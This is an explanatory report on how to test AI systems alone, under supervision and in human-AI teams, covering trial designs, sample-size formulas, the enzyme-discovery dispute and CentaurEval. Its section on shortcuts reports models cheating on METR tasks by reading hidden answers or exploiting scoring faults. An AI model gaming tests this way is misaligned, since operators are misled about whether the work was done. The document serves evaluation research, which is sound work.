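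Tests without human participants didn't reveal the problem. The models did well on medical exam questions about the same conditions. When the researchers replaced the participants with a language model playing the patient, the simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, and their scores on the scenarios showed no relationship to real people's scores. Bean, Payne and colleagues leave open whether newer models would close the gap.

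### Correlation neglect

*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical account of how adding information can leave a team worse off than one of its members. In its model, a person and an AI each hold pieces of evidence about a question with two possible answers. The *overlap*, λ, is the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. The person multiplies the AI's evidence by her *trust*, β, and adds the result to her own evidence, where β = 1 means taking the AI's evidence at face value.

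A perfectly rational person would allow for the overlap, and her team would never do worse than either member. *Correlation neglect* means failing to allow for it and so counting the shared evidence twice, like someone who reads the same agency report in two newspapers and feels doubly sure. If the person does this, there are three possible regions:

- In *complementarity*, the team is the most accurate, because the AI's new evidence outweighs the double-counting.
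- In *impairment*, the person alone is the most accurate, because a weak AI mostly repeats what she knows.
- In *automation*, the AI alone is the most accurate, because the person gives her own weaker evidence too much weight.

Let *r* be the AI's capability divided by the person's. The team is less accurate than the person alone (impairment) when *r* is below (β + 2λ − 2)/β, and less accurate than the AI alone (automation) when *r* is above (2β − 1 + √((2β − 1)² + 8βλ))/(4βλ). Take a person who is right 76% of the time and has β = 1. If half the AI's evidence overlaps with hers (λ = 0.5), there is no impairment, and the team is the most accurate until *r* reaches 1.62, where the AI alone is right about 82% of the time. If the overlap is 90%, the team is the most accurate only when *r* is between 0.80 and 1.07, where the AI alone is right between about 74% and 77% of the time. Lower trust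 (a smaller β) makes impairment rarer, but it also lets a less capable AI beat the team.

The harm in the impairment region can be slight. With an overlap of 90%, a weak AI never lowers this person's performance by as much as one percentage point. Double-counting therefore probably doesn't explain the results of the Oxford trial, especially because the model assumes that all the AI's evidence reaches the person, and in the trial much of it didn't.

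Kong and colleagues applied the model to data from ChatBench, an experiment in which online workers answered multiple-choice questions, saw an AI's answer and could then change their own. Overall, the workers' accuracy rose from 61.2% to 82.4%. Those paired with GPT-4o reached 85.1%, but GPT-4o alone scored 88.4%, which puts that pairing in the automation region. With the weaker Llama-3.1-8b, the team scored 79.5% and the AI alone 78.7%, too close to tell which did better.

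The workers gave the AI only about a quarter of the weight it deserved (β = 0.285), and the estimated overlaps were 0.07 for GPT-4o and 0.13 for Llama. At such low overlaps, β would have to exceed about 1.75 to cause any impairment. The data therefore support the idea that people hold back a strong AI, mainly by trusting it too little, but they don't test the prediction that a weak AI does harm. If the model is right about automation, a team score that overstates the current AI's ability may understate the ability of a better AI that replaces it.

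### Setting up the comparison

The team condition needs a written protocol saying who does what. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes three-way comparisons as one way to track how far AI could take over AI research, and points out that what a team advantage means depends on this protocol. If the person mainly checks the AI's work and the team beats the AI alone, checking still improves the output. If the person and the AI work on separate parts and rarely interact, the same advantage provides no evidence about checking. Suppose the charity's bookkeeper enters all the foreign-currency payments and the agent enters the rest. A gain over the agent alone might only mean that the agent is bad at foreign currency. It wouldn't show whether the bookkeeper catches the agent's mistakes.

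The result also depends on who the people are and which tasks they do. Chan and colleagues advise stating how skilled the participants are, and they expect teams to do better on long, vague tasks and AI alone to do better on well-defined ones. Given the findings on feedback, the tester should also record how much practice the participants have had with the AI, and report results from early and later tasks separately.

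All three conditions should use the same tasks, and the tester should record a result for each task in each condition. On CentaurEval, a coding benchmark, the team beat both the human alone and the AI alone, but the separate averages show only how large the gains were, not which tasks they came from. With paired results, the tester can look at the tasks that the team got right and the AI alone got wrong, and see what the person contributed. People remember tasks they have seen, so someone who did a task alone ideally shouldn't get it again in the team condition.

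### How many tasks

Pairing also reduces the number of tasks needed, because a task that is hard in one condition tends to be hard in the others, and this shared difficulty drops out of the difference. Khosravi and Huo give a formula for the number of tasks, *n*, that is enough to show that a team beats both its members:

***n* = (z₁ + z₂)² × σ²/Δ²**

Δ is the true gain, and σ is the standard deviation, across tasks, of the difference between the two scores. z₁ depends on the accepted risk of declaring a gain that isn't there, and is 1.645 for a risk of 5%. z₂ depends on the *power*, the chance of detecting gains that are real. The power to detect both gains is at least 80% if each comparison misses a real gain no more than 10% of the time, which makes z₂ 1.282.

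With σ = 0.5 and Δ = 0.05, the formula gives (1.645 + 1.282)² × (0.5/0.05)², or about 860 tasks. If each task is scored as right or wrong, these values correspond to only the team succeeding on about 15% of tasks and only the AI succeeding on about 10%. Without pairing, and with success rates of 80% and 75%, the same precision would require about 1,190 tasks in each condition.

The tester should do the calculation for both gains and use the larger number of tasks. If the team beats the human by 20 points but the AI by only 5, the test must be large enough to detect the 5-point gain. Because the calculation squares the gain, a gain half as large needs four times as many tasks, so showing a gain of 2.5 points would take over 3,400. At 200 edits a month, the charity can hope to detect only large gains in a reasonable time. A small test that finds no clear gain is not evidence that the team and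 the AI are equally good.

### Replaying tasks after deployment

When a human and an AI work together, their employer sees only their joint results, not how each would have done the same tasks alone. Khosravi and Huo propose recovering some of the missing results by *replay*, in which one party does the task again without the other. To replay a bookkeeping task, the AI would need a copy of the ledger as it stood when the request arrived, because the current ledger already includes the finished work. A human replay would need a bookkeeper who hasn't seen the request.

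Replays cost money, so the tester replays only some tasks. The tester selects them at random, because staff might choose the ones that went wrong. Every task has a known chance of being selected, and the tester later corrects for differences between these chances. In this invented example, the charity replays difficult requests more often than routine ones because it is less sure how the agent would do on them.

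| | Routine | Difficult | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Chance of replay | 10% | 50% | |
| Replays by the agent alone | 80 | 100 | 180 |
| Right answers in the replays | 76 | 60 | 136 |
| Estimated right answers on all requests | 76 ÷ 0.1 = 760 | 60 ÷ 0.5 = 120 | 880 |

The agent got 136 of 180 replays right, or 76%, but that figure is too low as an estimate for all requests because difficult ones made up more than half the replays. Weighting each replay by the inverse of its chance of being selected gives an estimate of 88%. If the team got 92% right, its gain over the agent alone is about 4 points, not the 16 given by the unweighted figure.

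Khosravi and Huo improve on this by first predicting the missing result and then using the replays to correct the prediction. For each task, the estimated gain is

***T* − *m* − (*R*/*q*)(*Y* − *m*)**

where *T* is the team's result, *m* the predicted result of the AI alone, *Y* its actual result, *q* the chance of replay, and *R* is 1 if a replay took place and 0 if not. Suppose the team succeeded (*T* = 1), the tester expected the AI alone to succeed with 90% probability (*m* = 0.9), and it would actually have failed (*Y* = 0). With *q* = 0.2, the estimate is 0.1 if there is no replay and 4.6 if there is. Neither is the true gain of 1, but 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 4.6 = 1, so the estimates are right on average. That is true however bad the predictions are, though bad predictions make the estimates noisier.

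A tester who replays fewer tasks has to observe the team on more tasks. In the earlier calculation, suppose the average squared error of the predictions is 0.1 and the tester replays a fifth of the tasks. The variance rises from 0.25 to 0.25 − 0.1 + 0.1/0.2 = 0.65, and the test needs about 2,230 tasks instead of 860. But only about 445 of them need a replay, so this is worthwhile if the team's results are plentiful and replays are expensive.

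Khosravi and Huo also work out how to divide a fixed budget between human and AI replays. Their rule is to replay a task more often when its result is hard to predict, when the replay is cheap and when the gain in question is close to zero. In simulations where one gain was much harder to establish than the other, the rule led to the correct conclusion, that the team beat both members, 77% of the time, against 65% for a standard method that ignores the size of the gains. When the two gains were equally hard to establish, the rule did worse than the standard method, at 39% against 44%. The simulations used 3,000 tasks plus a pilot of 500 on which all three results were known, which is more than a small organisation could manage.

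### Usage data

Companies that provide AI have records of millions of conversations, which may be easier to use than an experiment but don't separate the AI's contribution from the user's. The Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Anthropic's models, includes the longest tasks that succeed in real conversations. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* that such a figure describes a human and an AI together, because the user picks tasks that suit the AI, corrects its output, solves parts of the problem and steers it over several turns.

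These effects can be large. In an office where half the work is routine and half is difficult, an AI that gets 90% of the routine tasks and 40% of the difficult ones right would score 65% on all the work. If staff learned to give it routine tasks nine times out of ten, its recorded score would be 85%. If they also corrected half its errors before anyone counted them, the recorded score would rise to 92.5%.

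Replaying recorded tasks with the AI alone removes the effect of staff correcting its work, but not the effect of staff choosing which tasks to give it, because the tasks they kept for themselves are not in the records. To estimate how the AI would do if it took over the whole job, the tester has to draw tasks from all the office's work, including tasks nobody has tried giving to the AI.

### The case for testing teams first

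Kulveit and colleagues want AI research to shift its emphasis to how much a person can achieve with an AI. Researchers usually consider a problem solved when an AI working alone beats a human working alone. Kulveit and colleagues argue that, because developers work towards whatever the benchmarks measure, this standard encourages AI that replaces people, which is likely to lower wages and weaken human control. The standard also gives developers little reason to build systems that ask good questions, admit uncertainty or help their users learn. The paper cites Bansal and colleagues, who found that making an AI as accurate as possible on its own can make the human-AI team less useful, because people find the AI harder to predict.

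They acknowledge that testing with human participants is slow and expensive, but argue that researchers could share the infrastructure and save the full tests for systems close to deployment. People also vary, especially in their skill at using AI, but they point out that experimenters in other fields have long handled variation by using larger samples and testing the same people under several conditions. For quick checks, they suggest simulated users, though they concede that current simulations probably underrepresent human biases and fatigue. The Oxford trial gives reason to be more doubtful about simulated users, since its simulated patients failed to predict how real people would do.

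Much of Kulveit and colleagues' case is about what developers should build. A tester can agree with it and still need to know what an AI system does without human help, which they do not dispute. They say that standalone tests answer a different question, and that a self-driving car "absolutely needs" them. They would start with standalone benchmarks as a screen that takes few resources, then test simulated teams, and finally test with real participants to inform decisions about deployment. That order makes sense for a product that people will use interactively. If a system will run without supervision, however, the decision about deployment depends on the standalone test, which must then be much more thorough than an initial screen.

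The disagreement is smaller in practice than it first appears. For a first experiment, Kulveit and colleagues propose giving real software problems to a human alone, an AI alone, a human and an AI working at the same time, and a human and an AI taking turns. This design includes the AI's unaided score, which is needed to tell whether the teams do better than the AI alone.

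## Testing the AI unaided

In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst published his tests of Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin that seemed to do arithmetic, tapping out the answers with his hoof. A commission of experts had found no trickery, and Hans could answer strangers while his owner, Wilhelm von Osten, was away. Pfungst compared how Hans did when the questioner knew the answer with how he did when nobody present knew it. For addition, two people each whispered one number into the horse's ear, so neither knew the sum. Hans was right about nine times in ten when the questioner knew the answer, and less than one time in ten when nobody did.

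Pfungst then worked out how the questioners were helping. Without knowing it, they leaned forward slightly to watch the hoof and straightened up when the taps reached the right number, and Hans stopped when he saw them move. Sending von Osten away had made little difference because strangers who knew the answer gave the same signal.

People can help an AI system in much the same way. Suppose a user asks a model yes-or-no questions and writes "Are you sure?" whenever the answer is wrong. A model that always switches its answer when challenged will score 100%, however poor its first answers were. The user detects all the errors, even though they never tell the model anything about the subject. So in an unaided test, nobody who could recognise a right answer should be able to influence the run.

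### The protocol

The tester first tries out prompts and tools on practice tasks. The test itself has seven steps, which the charity could follow for its ledger agent.

1. Freeze the AI system. The tester records the model version, prompts, tools, time limits and anything the agent has stored in memory, and then changes none of them. The harness can matter a great deal, as when ARC Prize scored GPT-6 Astra at 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another on the games of ARC-AGI-3. Memory matters because an agent with notes on the bookkeeper's past corrections brings some of her work into the test.
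2. Choose tasks the system has not seen. They should be a random sample of the work that the claim covers, not tasks that somebody picked by hand. The charity could use requests that arrive after the freeze, so that neither the training data nor the agent's notes can contain the answers.
3. Fix the number of attempts. A system that succeeds 20% of the time has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts (1 − 0.8¹⁰). If the harness makes ten attempts and selects one automatically, the selection is part of the system. If a person selects, the result is a team score.
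4. Send no human message after the start. The tester grants permissions beforehand, and a program answers every question from the agent with the same sentence, that nobody is available. Even "continue" is a message, because the person who sends it has noticed that the agent stopped too early.
5. Log every human act, including approvals, restarts and repairs to the output. A run in which somebody stepped in counts as a failure. If 70 of 100 runs succeed without help, 10 fail and 20 receive help, the unaided score is 70%. Leaving out the 20 would raise it to 87.5%, which is misleading because people mostly step in when a run is going badly.
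6. Grade independently. The grader should see the unedited output, apply criteria that the tester wrote before the run, and not know whether a person or an AI did the work. For the charity, an outside accountant could check the ledger against the bank statements.
7. Repeat the test, on new tasks and on the same ones, since a system can succeed on one run and fail on the next.

Few published results come with a full record of what people did. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) comes fairly close. It describes a test in which Claude models designed small proteins to bind to 15 targets. Anthropic asked for 30 designs per target, two outside companies made and tested the designs, and 354 of the 1,320 worked. Anthropic published the prompt and listed what its staff did: they approved requests such as network access and running code, fixed infrastructure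 faults, and ordered the finished designs.

That list shows that the approvals were interventions, since a refusal would have changed what the system did. Strictly speaking, the result is therefore a supervised score, although staff gave no scientific guidance during the runs. Granting the permissions in advance would have avoided the problem. The prompt probably contributed much more than the approvals did. It ran to about 30,000 tokens (words or parts of words), roughly the length of a novella. A test can still count as unaided if the tester writes the prompt beforehand, but the score then applies to Claude with that prompt, and a laboratory that writes its own two-sentence prompt shouldn't expect the same result.

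### The enzyme dispute

On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* that Claude had "autonomously discovered" an enzyme system, with "only high-level direction from our scientists". The system includes a reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. The gene for this enzyme lies beside a gene for a partner protein and an array of repeated DNA sequences. Anthropic named the combination ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptase. The array resembles the one in CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that biologists adapted for gene editing, but nobody yet knows what ART does.

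*Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system* (Goel, 2026) reports that about 950 Claude agents examined more than 200,000 known reverse transcriptases in roughly 21 hours, picked out some 3,500 candidates, narrowed them to 20 and wrote detailed reports on those. According to SMARTmania's *Claude prošel miliardy genetických záznamů a našel ve virech něco*, a Czech account, a supervising agent sent another agent to inspect the DNA next to an unusual group of the enzymes. The second agent read the DNA as plain text, noticed the repeats and called the region "spectacular". It then counted the repeats, measured the gaps between them and compared them with known systems. Because the 950 agents were dividing up one search, they count as one attempt under the protocol.

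People had already made several choices that could have helped the agents. They had used expert knowledge to choose the problem, for example. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues explain in Anthropic's technical report on the finding, *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, that microbes often carry reverse transcriptases alongside a partner protein and non-coding RNA. That made the neighbouring DNA a promising place to look. Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin quoted by Scripps News, points out that four of the report's six authors are senior molecular biologists. A novice might have sent the same agents to search a family of enzymes with nothing interesting in the neighbouring DNA.

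The prompt also contained hints. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, a reprint from the New York Times, reports that the scientists gave the agents five example enzymes but did not describe their exact prompts. According to SMARTmania, the instructions were to look for unknown partner genes right beside the enzyme and did not mention repeats. If so, people told the agents roughly where to look, but the agents worked out for themselves that the repeats mattered. Rerunning the search without the hint about partner genes would show how much that hint contributed.

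People can also help by picking the best result. The agents produced 20 reports, and Anthropic's announcement was about one finding. If scientists read the reports and chose the most promising, they supplied some of the judgement about what was worth pursuing. The number of searches they ran would also matter. Ten further runs reportedly missed the pattern. If those runs were true repeats of the search, its success rate is probably low, because a search that succeeded more than 26% of the time would fail ten times in a row less than 5% of the time. The original success shouldn't count as an eleventh trial, because nobody would have been checking for this pattern if the first search had missed it.

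After the search, a person may repair the output before anyone grades it. Comparing the agent's original report with the published claims would show whether this happened. Between the two, Anthropic's scientists analysed the finding, synthesised the system in their laboratory and found that the array produces a series of distinct short RNAs. Diario TI's *Anthropic usa agentes de Claude para hallar un patrón biológico inédito* adds that scientists prepared the samples and made the final interpretation. The laboratory result supports the agent's hypothesis, but it came from the team's work.

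The last way human work could have contributed is through the training data, and most of the public dispute was about this. Some earlier work was certainly public. Diario TI notes that a 2021 article in the *Journal of Virology* had already described one such enzyme in a virus called MarsHill, and a non-coding region next to it, but Anthropic's claim was about the repeats and the partner gene. Days after the announcement, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that he and his colleagues had been studying the same systems for four years and had identified both features more than a year earlier.

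Mestre had not published this work, but he had shared it with Claude. The Irish Times reports that he gave Claude drafts of his dissertation and of a manuscript on the enzymes. The New York Times reviewed his messages, figures and conversations with Claude, which seemed to show that Claude was extensively involved in his research. Mestre also noticed that Anthropic's agents had used the same 2022 experiment, on RNA from infected microbes, that his group had analysed. Anthropic replied that it knew of no published work describing ART, that Claude was "not trained on any user transcripts", and that its molecular biology team had no access to them.

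Mestre doesn't claim to have proof that Anthropic took his work. He told CNN, in an article that Scripps News carried, that his information might somehow have entered the training data. He found it more plausible that the search involved more prior knowledge and human direction than "autonomous discovery" suggests.

If Anthropic's denial is true, Claude was not trained on Mestre's conversations, but it could still have learned about the enzymes from public documents. A company that Mestre advised filed a patent in 2023 covering reverse transcriptases that included the ones he had found. Patent offices normally publish applications after 18 months, so the enzymes may have been public before the search, though the patent may list the enzymes without mentioning the repeats. Anthropic also describes a single team that does everything from training Claude in biology to running the laboratory experiments,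 so the team's specialists may have contributed to the model as well as to the prompt.

Whether Mestre was first matters for scientific credit. Mestre's earlier work matters for a test of the agent only if it reached the agent, because independently rediscovering something shows the same ability as discovering it first.

Yoon and colleagues offer some evidence that the agent didn't simply recall the answer. They report that the session transcripts show it recognising the repeats while reading the DNA, and they trace this to signals inside the model, Claude Mythos 5, that respond to repeated DNA. So the agent quite likely noticed the repeats in the sequence. The evidence is weaker on why it found them worth investigating, because a model that had read about such arrays would presumably respond to the repeats too.

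The case therefore shows that Claude agents at least once carried out a large search and flagged a real pattern that, by the available accounts, their instructions didn't mention. An expert had chosen the enzyme family, and the agents had some hints about where to look. The case doesn't show how often they would succeed, whether they needed the hints, or whether earlier work on these enzymes influenced them.

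A test modelled on Pfungst's could answer part of this. An outsider could plant artificial repeat arrays beside randomly chosen enzymes, keep their positions secret from Anthropic's scientists, and count how many the agents found and how often they reported arrays that weren't there. Because the arrays would be new, neither the training data nor the prompt could reveal their positions. This would test whether agents notice repeats, but not whether they can tell which discoveries matter to biology.

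### Shortcuts that score as successes

A test without any human involvement can still give the wrong result, for instance because the AI system found a way to score well without doing the work. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, has had to deal with this problem when measuring a model's *time horizon*, which is the length of task the model can complete at a stated success rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled human.

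To build a time horizon, METR collects tasks, mostly in software, that a program can score. It estimates how long each task takes a skilled person, usually by timing people who do it. The AI system then attempts the tasks several times without help, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures. One way to write the curve is

***p* = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵏ)**

where *p* is the chance of success, *t* the time the task takes a person, *h* the 50% time horizon and *k* how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is 1/2. The horizon says nothing about how long the AI itself works, and the horizon for an 80% success rate is considerably shorter.

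The calculation depends on what counts as a success. A model may read a hidden answer or exploit a fault in the scoring program, and the tester has to decide whether to count that run as a success, count it as a failure or exclude it. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at tasks that take a person 16 hours. It succeeds honestly in 40, fails honestly in 20 and cheats in the other 40. With *k* = 1, the three choices give very different horizons.

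| Treatment of the cheating runs | Success rate | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 40% | 10.7 hours |
| Leave them out | 67% | 32 hours |
| Count them as successes | 80% | 64 hours |

METR found an even larger spread when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. The horizon was 11.3 hours when counting cheating runs as failures and over 270 hours when counting them as successes. METR's third figure, 71 hours, falls between the two, as one would expect if it excludes the cheating runs. METR doesn't consider these figures robust. It had warned in May that its tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so the two larger figures depend on extrapolating well beyond that range.

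For a decision about deployment, runs in which the model cheated should count as failures, because the operator didn't get the work. That may understate the model's ability, since it might have done some of those tasks honestly without a shortcut available. Leaving the runs out amounts to assuming that the model would have done as well on those tasks as on the rest, which is probably too generous if it cheats more when a task is too hard for it. Counting them as successes measures the ability to get past the scoring program, which may be worth knowing in a security test but is little evidence of whether the model can do the work. The best remedy is to close the loophole and run those tasks again. The tester has to read the transcripts first, because the scores look the same whether or not the model cheated.

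### Failures that hide an ability

The opposite error is to conclude that the system lacks an ability because it failed, when the tester didn't bring that ability out. *Elicitation* is the effort to bring out what a model can do, using prompts, tools and training.

Anthropic's protein test shows how much a test's setup can matter. When Claude Mythos Preview worked on all its targets in one 48-hour session, 26.7% of its designs bound successfully, compared with 35.1% when each target had its own 24-hour session. Working on one target at a time may not fully explain the gain, because the separate sessions also allowed more computing time per target and the sets of targets differed slightly. On one difficult target, TNFα, Mythos Preview failed altogether, while Claude Opus 4.8, generally the weaker model, produced several working designs. Anthropic doesn't know why. Someone who had tested only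 Mythos Preview might have concluded that neither model could do the task.

Some failures happen because the model stops too early. *Anthropic отрицает, что обучала Claude саботажу пользователей* (2026), a Russian news report, describes Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos 5.2 on open-ended research tasks. In 63% of sessions of medium difficulty, the model stopped without running an experiment. Further tests showed that changes to the instructions and harness could reduce early stopping. The sessions that stopped early count as failures for an operator who uses the original harness, but they are poor evidence that the model can't do research.

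According to the same report, Anthropic secretly restricted Claude Fable 5's help with developing advanced language models for two days after launching the model in June 2026. An outside tester who measured that kind of work on those days would have got a low score and had no way to know why. Only someone who controls the model can fully freeze the system, so other testers should at least ask the provider what restrictions apply and repeat a few tasks on different days.

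For a failure to be informative, the tester should rule out ordinary explanations. The system should pass some easier tasks with the same tools and permissions, which shows that the harness works. The tester should read the failed runs and fix any failure unrelated to the required property, such as a rejected file format. It also makes sense to raise the time and token limits on practice tasks until the score stops improving. The tester should put in at least as much effort as a serious user would. For a claim that a system can't carry out a cyberattack, that user is a well-funded attacker, who might also retrain the model. The model may still perform below its ability, so even in a careful test, a failure is evidence only about what the system does after that much effort.

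Elicitation can also turn into help. Suppose the charity's tester reviews a month the agent failed, sees that it missed a duplicate invoice, and adds "check for duplicates" to the prompt. Rerunning that month then no longer tests whether the agent notices duplicates on its own. To avoid this, the tester should do all the tuning on practice tasks and then use one prompt for every test task. If the prompt changes after that, the tester has to start again with new test tasks.

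### Errors that the grader misses

An AI system's score can also be too high, even without help or cheating, if nobody checks the output properly. A system that succeeds half the time will score 70% if its grader also passes 40% of the failures.

In an early example from materials science, a team led by Yan Zeng and Gerbrand Ceder at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory published results in November 2023 from A-Lab, where robots carried out experiments and machine-learning tools planned and interpreted them. According to Chemistry World (2024), the team reported that A-Lab had made 41 new compounds out of 58 attempted (71%) in 17 days of independent operation. The chemists Robert Palgrave and Leslie Schoop repeated the analysis with colleagues and concluded that A-Lab had probably discovered no new compounds.

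The critics' main objection was that A-Lab's calculations did not account for disorder. In many crystals, atoms of different elements share the same set of positions more or less at random. The calculations gave every element its own positions, so a known disordered material could look like a new, ordered one. Palgrave said two thirds of the predicted compounds were ordered versions of materials chemists already knew in disordered form. The critics also found that the AI had analysed the X-ray measurements at a beginner's level and sometimes misidentified what was in the sample.

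Ceder had replied to Palgrave's first criticisms in December 2023 with additional data that he said confirmed the syntheses. He agreed that a person could analyse the samples better but said the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve. That is a fair answer to the complaint that a human expert would have done better, but it doesn't justify using the laboratory's own analysis to decide whether its experiments succeeded, because any mistake in the analysis then carries over into the success rate. An independent chemist could have graded the samples afterwards without making the laboratory any less autonomous.

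Kirgis and colleagues used better-qualified graders in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Because the papers were unpublished, the agents were unlikely to have seen the answers in their training data. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors graded the results and rejected both. A further run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had much the same outcome. Graders who checked only whether the agents could build and run the experiments would have judged them favourably.

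Two papers are too few to estimate how often such agents would succeed. The original authors, who graded the results, had spent months on the same questions. That put them in a good position to spot a weak result, but they might also have undervalued an approach that differed from their own. Adding reviewers who had no stake in either version and didn't know which one came from the AI would help to show which of these explained any low grade.

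## Testing the AI under supervision

Many AI systems will have a supervisor when they are in use, so an unaided test would measure them under the wrong conditions. If the charity plans to keep its bookkeeper involved, it needs to score the ledger agent under her supervision, but it is hard to do this without crediting the agent with her work.

The tester should first write a rule for what the supervisor may do, based on the supervision stated in the claim. The charity's rule might let the bookkeeper answer any question the agent asks and fix entries during one half-hour check each week, but not let her watch the agent work and steer it. If she breaks the rule, the run counts as a failure, just as a run in an unaided test does if someone helps the agent.

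### Recording interventions

The tester should log each intervention's type, how long it took, and whether the run would have failed without it. Most interventions fall into four types.

| Type | Example from the ledger | What the bookkeeper supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Clarify | The agent asks which of two projects a payment belongs to, and she answers | A fact missing from the records |
| Correct | She points out that the agent entered a £540 invoice as £450 | Noticing the error |
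| Choose | The agent offers two ways to split a shared bill, and she picks one | The judgement between them |
| Take over | She makes the entry herself | The whole edit |

The log should also record who started the exchange. An agent that asks about an unclear payment has shown that it can recognize when it needs to ask, but if the bookkeeper explains the payment without being asked, she has noticed the gap for the agent.

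The time spent on supervision includes reading and watching as well as typing. Two one-minute corrections a day take much more than two minutes if the bookkeeper has to read 200 entries to find them. Similarly, human code review has become the constraint at Anthropic as Claude writes more of the code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

It is harder to establish whether the run would have failed if the supervisor had not intervened, because she never sees that outcome. The tester can find out by saving a copy of the system and its files just before she first intervenes, then restarting from that copy with an automatic reply that nobody is available.

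Suppose the charity runs 100 test jobs. The bookkeeper stays out of 68 of them, and 60 of those succeed. She intervenes in the other 32, and 25 of those succeed, so the supervised score is 85%. When the tester restarts those 32 jobs without her, 7 succeed. The agent alone would have completed about 67 of the 100 jobs, so her help raised the score by about 18 points. Without the restarts, the tester would know only that the agent's unaided score was between 60% and 92%.

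The restarts should include the jobs that failed after she stepped in, because an intervention can also do harm. Each job should have several restarts, since results vary from run to run.

The type of intervention matters when the charity decides who should supervise. If most of the interventions that saved a job were clarifications, a volunteer who knows the projects could probably replace the bookkeeper, but if most were corrections, the charity needs someone who can spot a wrong entry.

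### CentaurEval

*CentaurEval* (Luo, Ni and colleagues, 2026), presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, compared four levels of human intervention in programming. The tasks came from 45 templates, each able to generate many variants, in software development, machine learning and data science. A program succeeded only if it passed every hidden test, including tests of speed and memory use, within an hour.

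- In the *human-only* condition, 45 students and recent graduates who regularly used AI coding tools each did two tasks without AI.
- In the *autonomous* condition, the coding agent GitHub Copilot did 450 tasks with no human input, though it could retry automatically up to 25 times. The researchers tested it with five models.
- In the *minimal intervention* condition, Copilot did the same 450 tasks while a researcher fixed certain technical faults.
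- In the *collaboration* condition, the 45 participants each did two more tasks and could use Copilot however they liked.

The table gives the pass rates. The AI in all of these results is Copilot running Claude Sonnet 4, the best of the five models.

| Condition | Attempts | Pass rate | 95% interval | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 450 | 0.67% | 0.23–1.94% | 1.3% | 0.7% | 0% |
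| AI with minimal intervention | 450 | 2.89% | 1.70–4.88% | 4.0% | 2.7% | 2.0% |
| Human alone | 90 | 18.89% | 12.1–28.2% | 36.7% | 13.3% | 6.7% |
| Human and AI together | 90 | 31.11% | 22.5–41.3% | 43.3% | 26.7% | 23.3% |

Of the other four models, Gemini 2.5 Pro passed 0.22% of tasks alone, while Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o passed none. With minimal intervention, their pass rates ranged from 0% to 2.22%.

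The paper's appendix lists the fixes that the researcher could make in the minimal condition: rerunning a correct command in the right software environment, installing a library that the project files already listed, repairing file permissions, switching to a free network port and setting a missing configuration value. The researcher could not help with reasoning, decisions or breaking down the problem. These rules are a good model for a supervised test because another researcher could apply them.

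Even these small repairs raised the number of passes from 3 to 13, and the average share of individual tests passed from 19% to 30%. Luo and colleagues treat the repairs as removing obstacles so that the model's reasoning becomes visible. For an operator, though, some of the repairs correct the agent's mistakes, such as running a command in the wrong environment. An unattended agent would have to notice and fix these itself.

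The AI's 0.67% score is low partly because of how the benchmark was made. The researchers kept a template only if Claude Sonnet 4, working alone, solved at most 1 of 20 tasks made from it, and GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each solved at most 1 of 10. They also made the task descriptions long-winded to make them harder for models to follow. Because the researchers selected the kinds of tasks that models had already failed, the low score confirms that the filter worked but doesn't estimate how often the models fail at programming in general.

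The researchers didn't filter the tasks this way for people, although they included tedious work to slow down anyone without AI. The benchmark therefore can't show that students program better than these models. The filter may also have inflated the benefit of minimal intervention, since it kept any task that the AI failed for purely technical reasons.

The comparison between people with and without Copilot is more informative. The same participants worked both ways, and the 12-point gain with Copilot is unlikely to be chance (*p* = 0.007). The AI was useful to them even though it almost never finished a task alone. In questionnaires, 51% said they had adopted a fundamentally different approach that the AI had proposed, so the person didn't always supply the strategy.

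The four conditions leave a wide gap between repairing file permissions and unrestricted collaboration. To find out what kind of help the AI needs, a tester could add one condition in which people only answer its questions and another in which they also point out errors.

The models were those available in Copilot in July 2025, and current agents are much stronger. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that newer agents may solve some tasks on their own that used to need a person.

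### Measuring the catch rate and the false override rate

When the supervisor reviews finished work, the review formula uses three numbers: the AI's accuracy before review, the catch rate and the false override rate. To measure them, the harness should save each answer before the supervisor opens it, and an independent grader should then mark both the saved answer and the final one.

A good AI makes few errors, so the catch rate may be based on only a few cases. The tester can add more by planting known errors. In this invented example, the agent makes 1,000 ledger entries in a test copy of the accounts. An outside accountant finds that 960 are right, so the agent's accuracy before review is 96%. The tester then changes 60 of the right entries to wrong ones and gives all 1,000 to the bookkeeper.

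| Entries the bookkeeper sees | Number | Right after her review | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 900 | 891 | False override rate of 1% |
| Wrong, the agent's own errors | 40 | 22 | Catch rate of 55% |
| Wrong, planted errors | 60 | 39 | Catch rate of 65% |

After review, 952 of the 1,000 entries are right, but this 95.2% is not the team score because it includes planted errors that the agent didn't make. Using the catch rate for the agent's own errors, the formula gives 0.96 × 0.99 + 0.04 × 0.55, or about 97.2%. The bookkeeper therefore adds only about 1.2 percentage points to the agent's 96% score alone.

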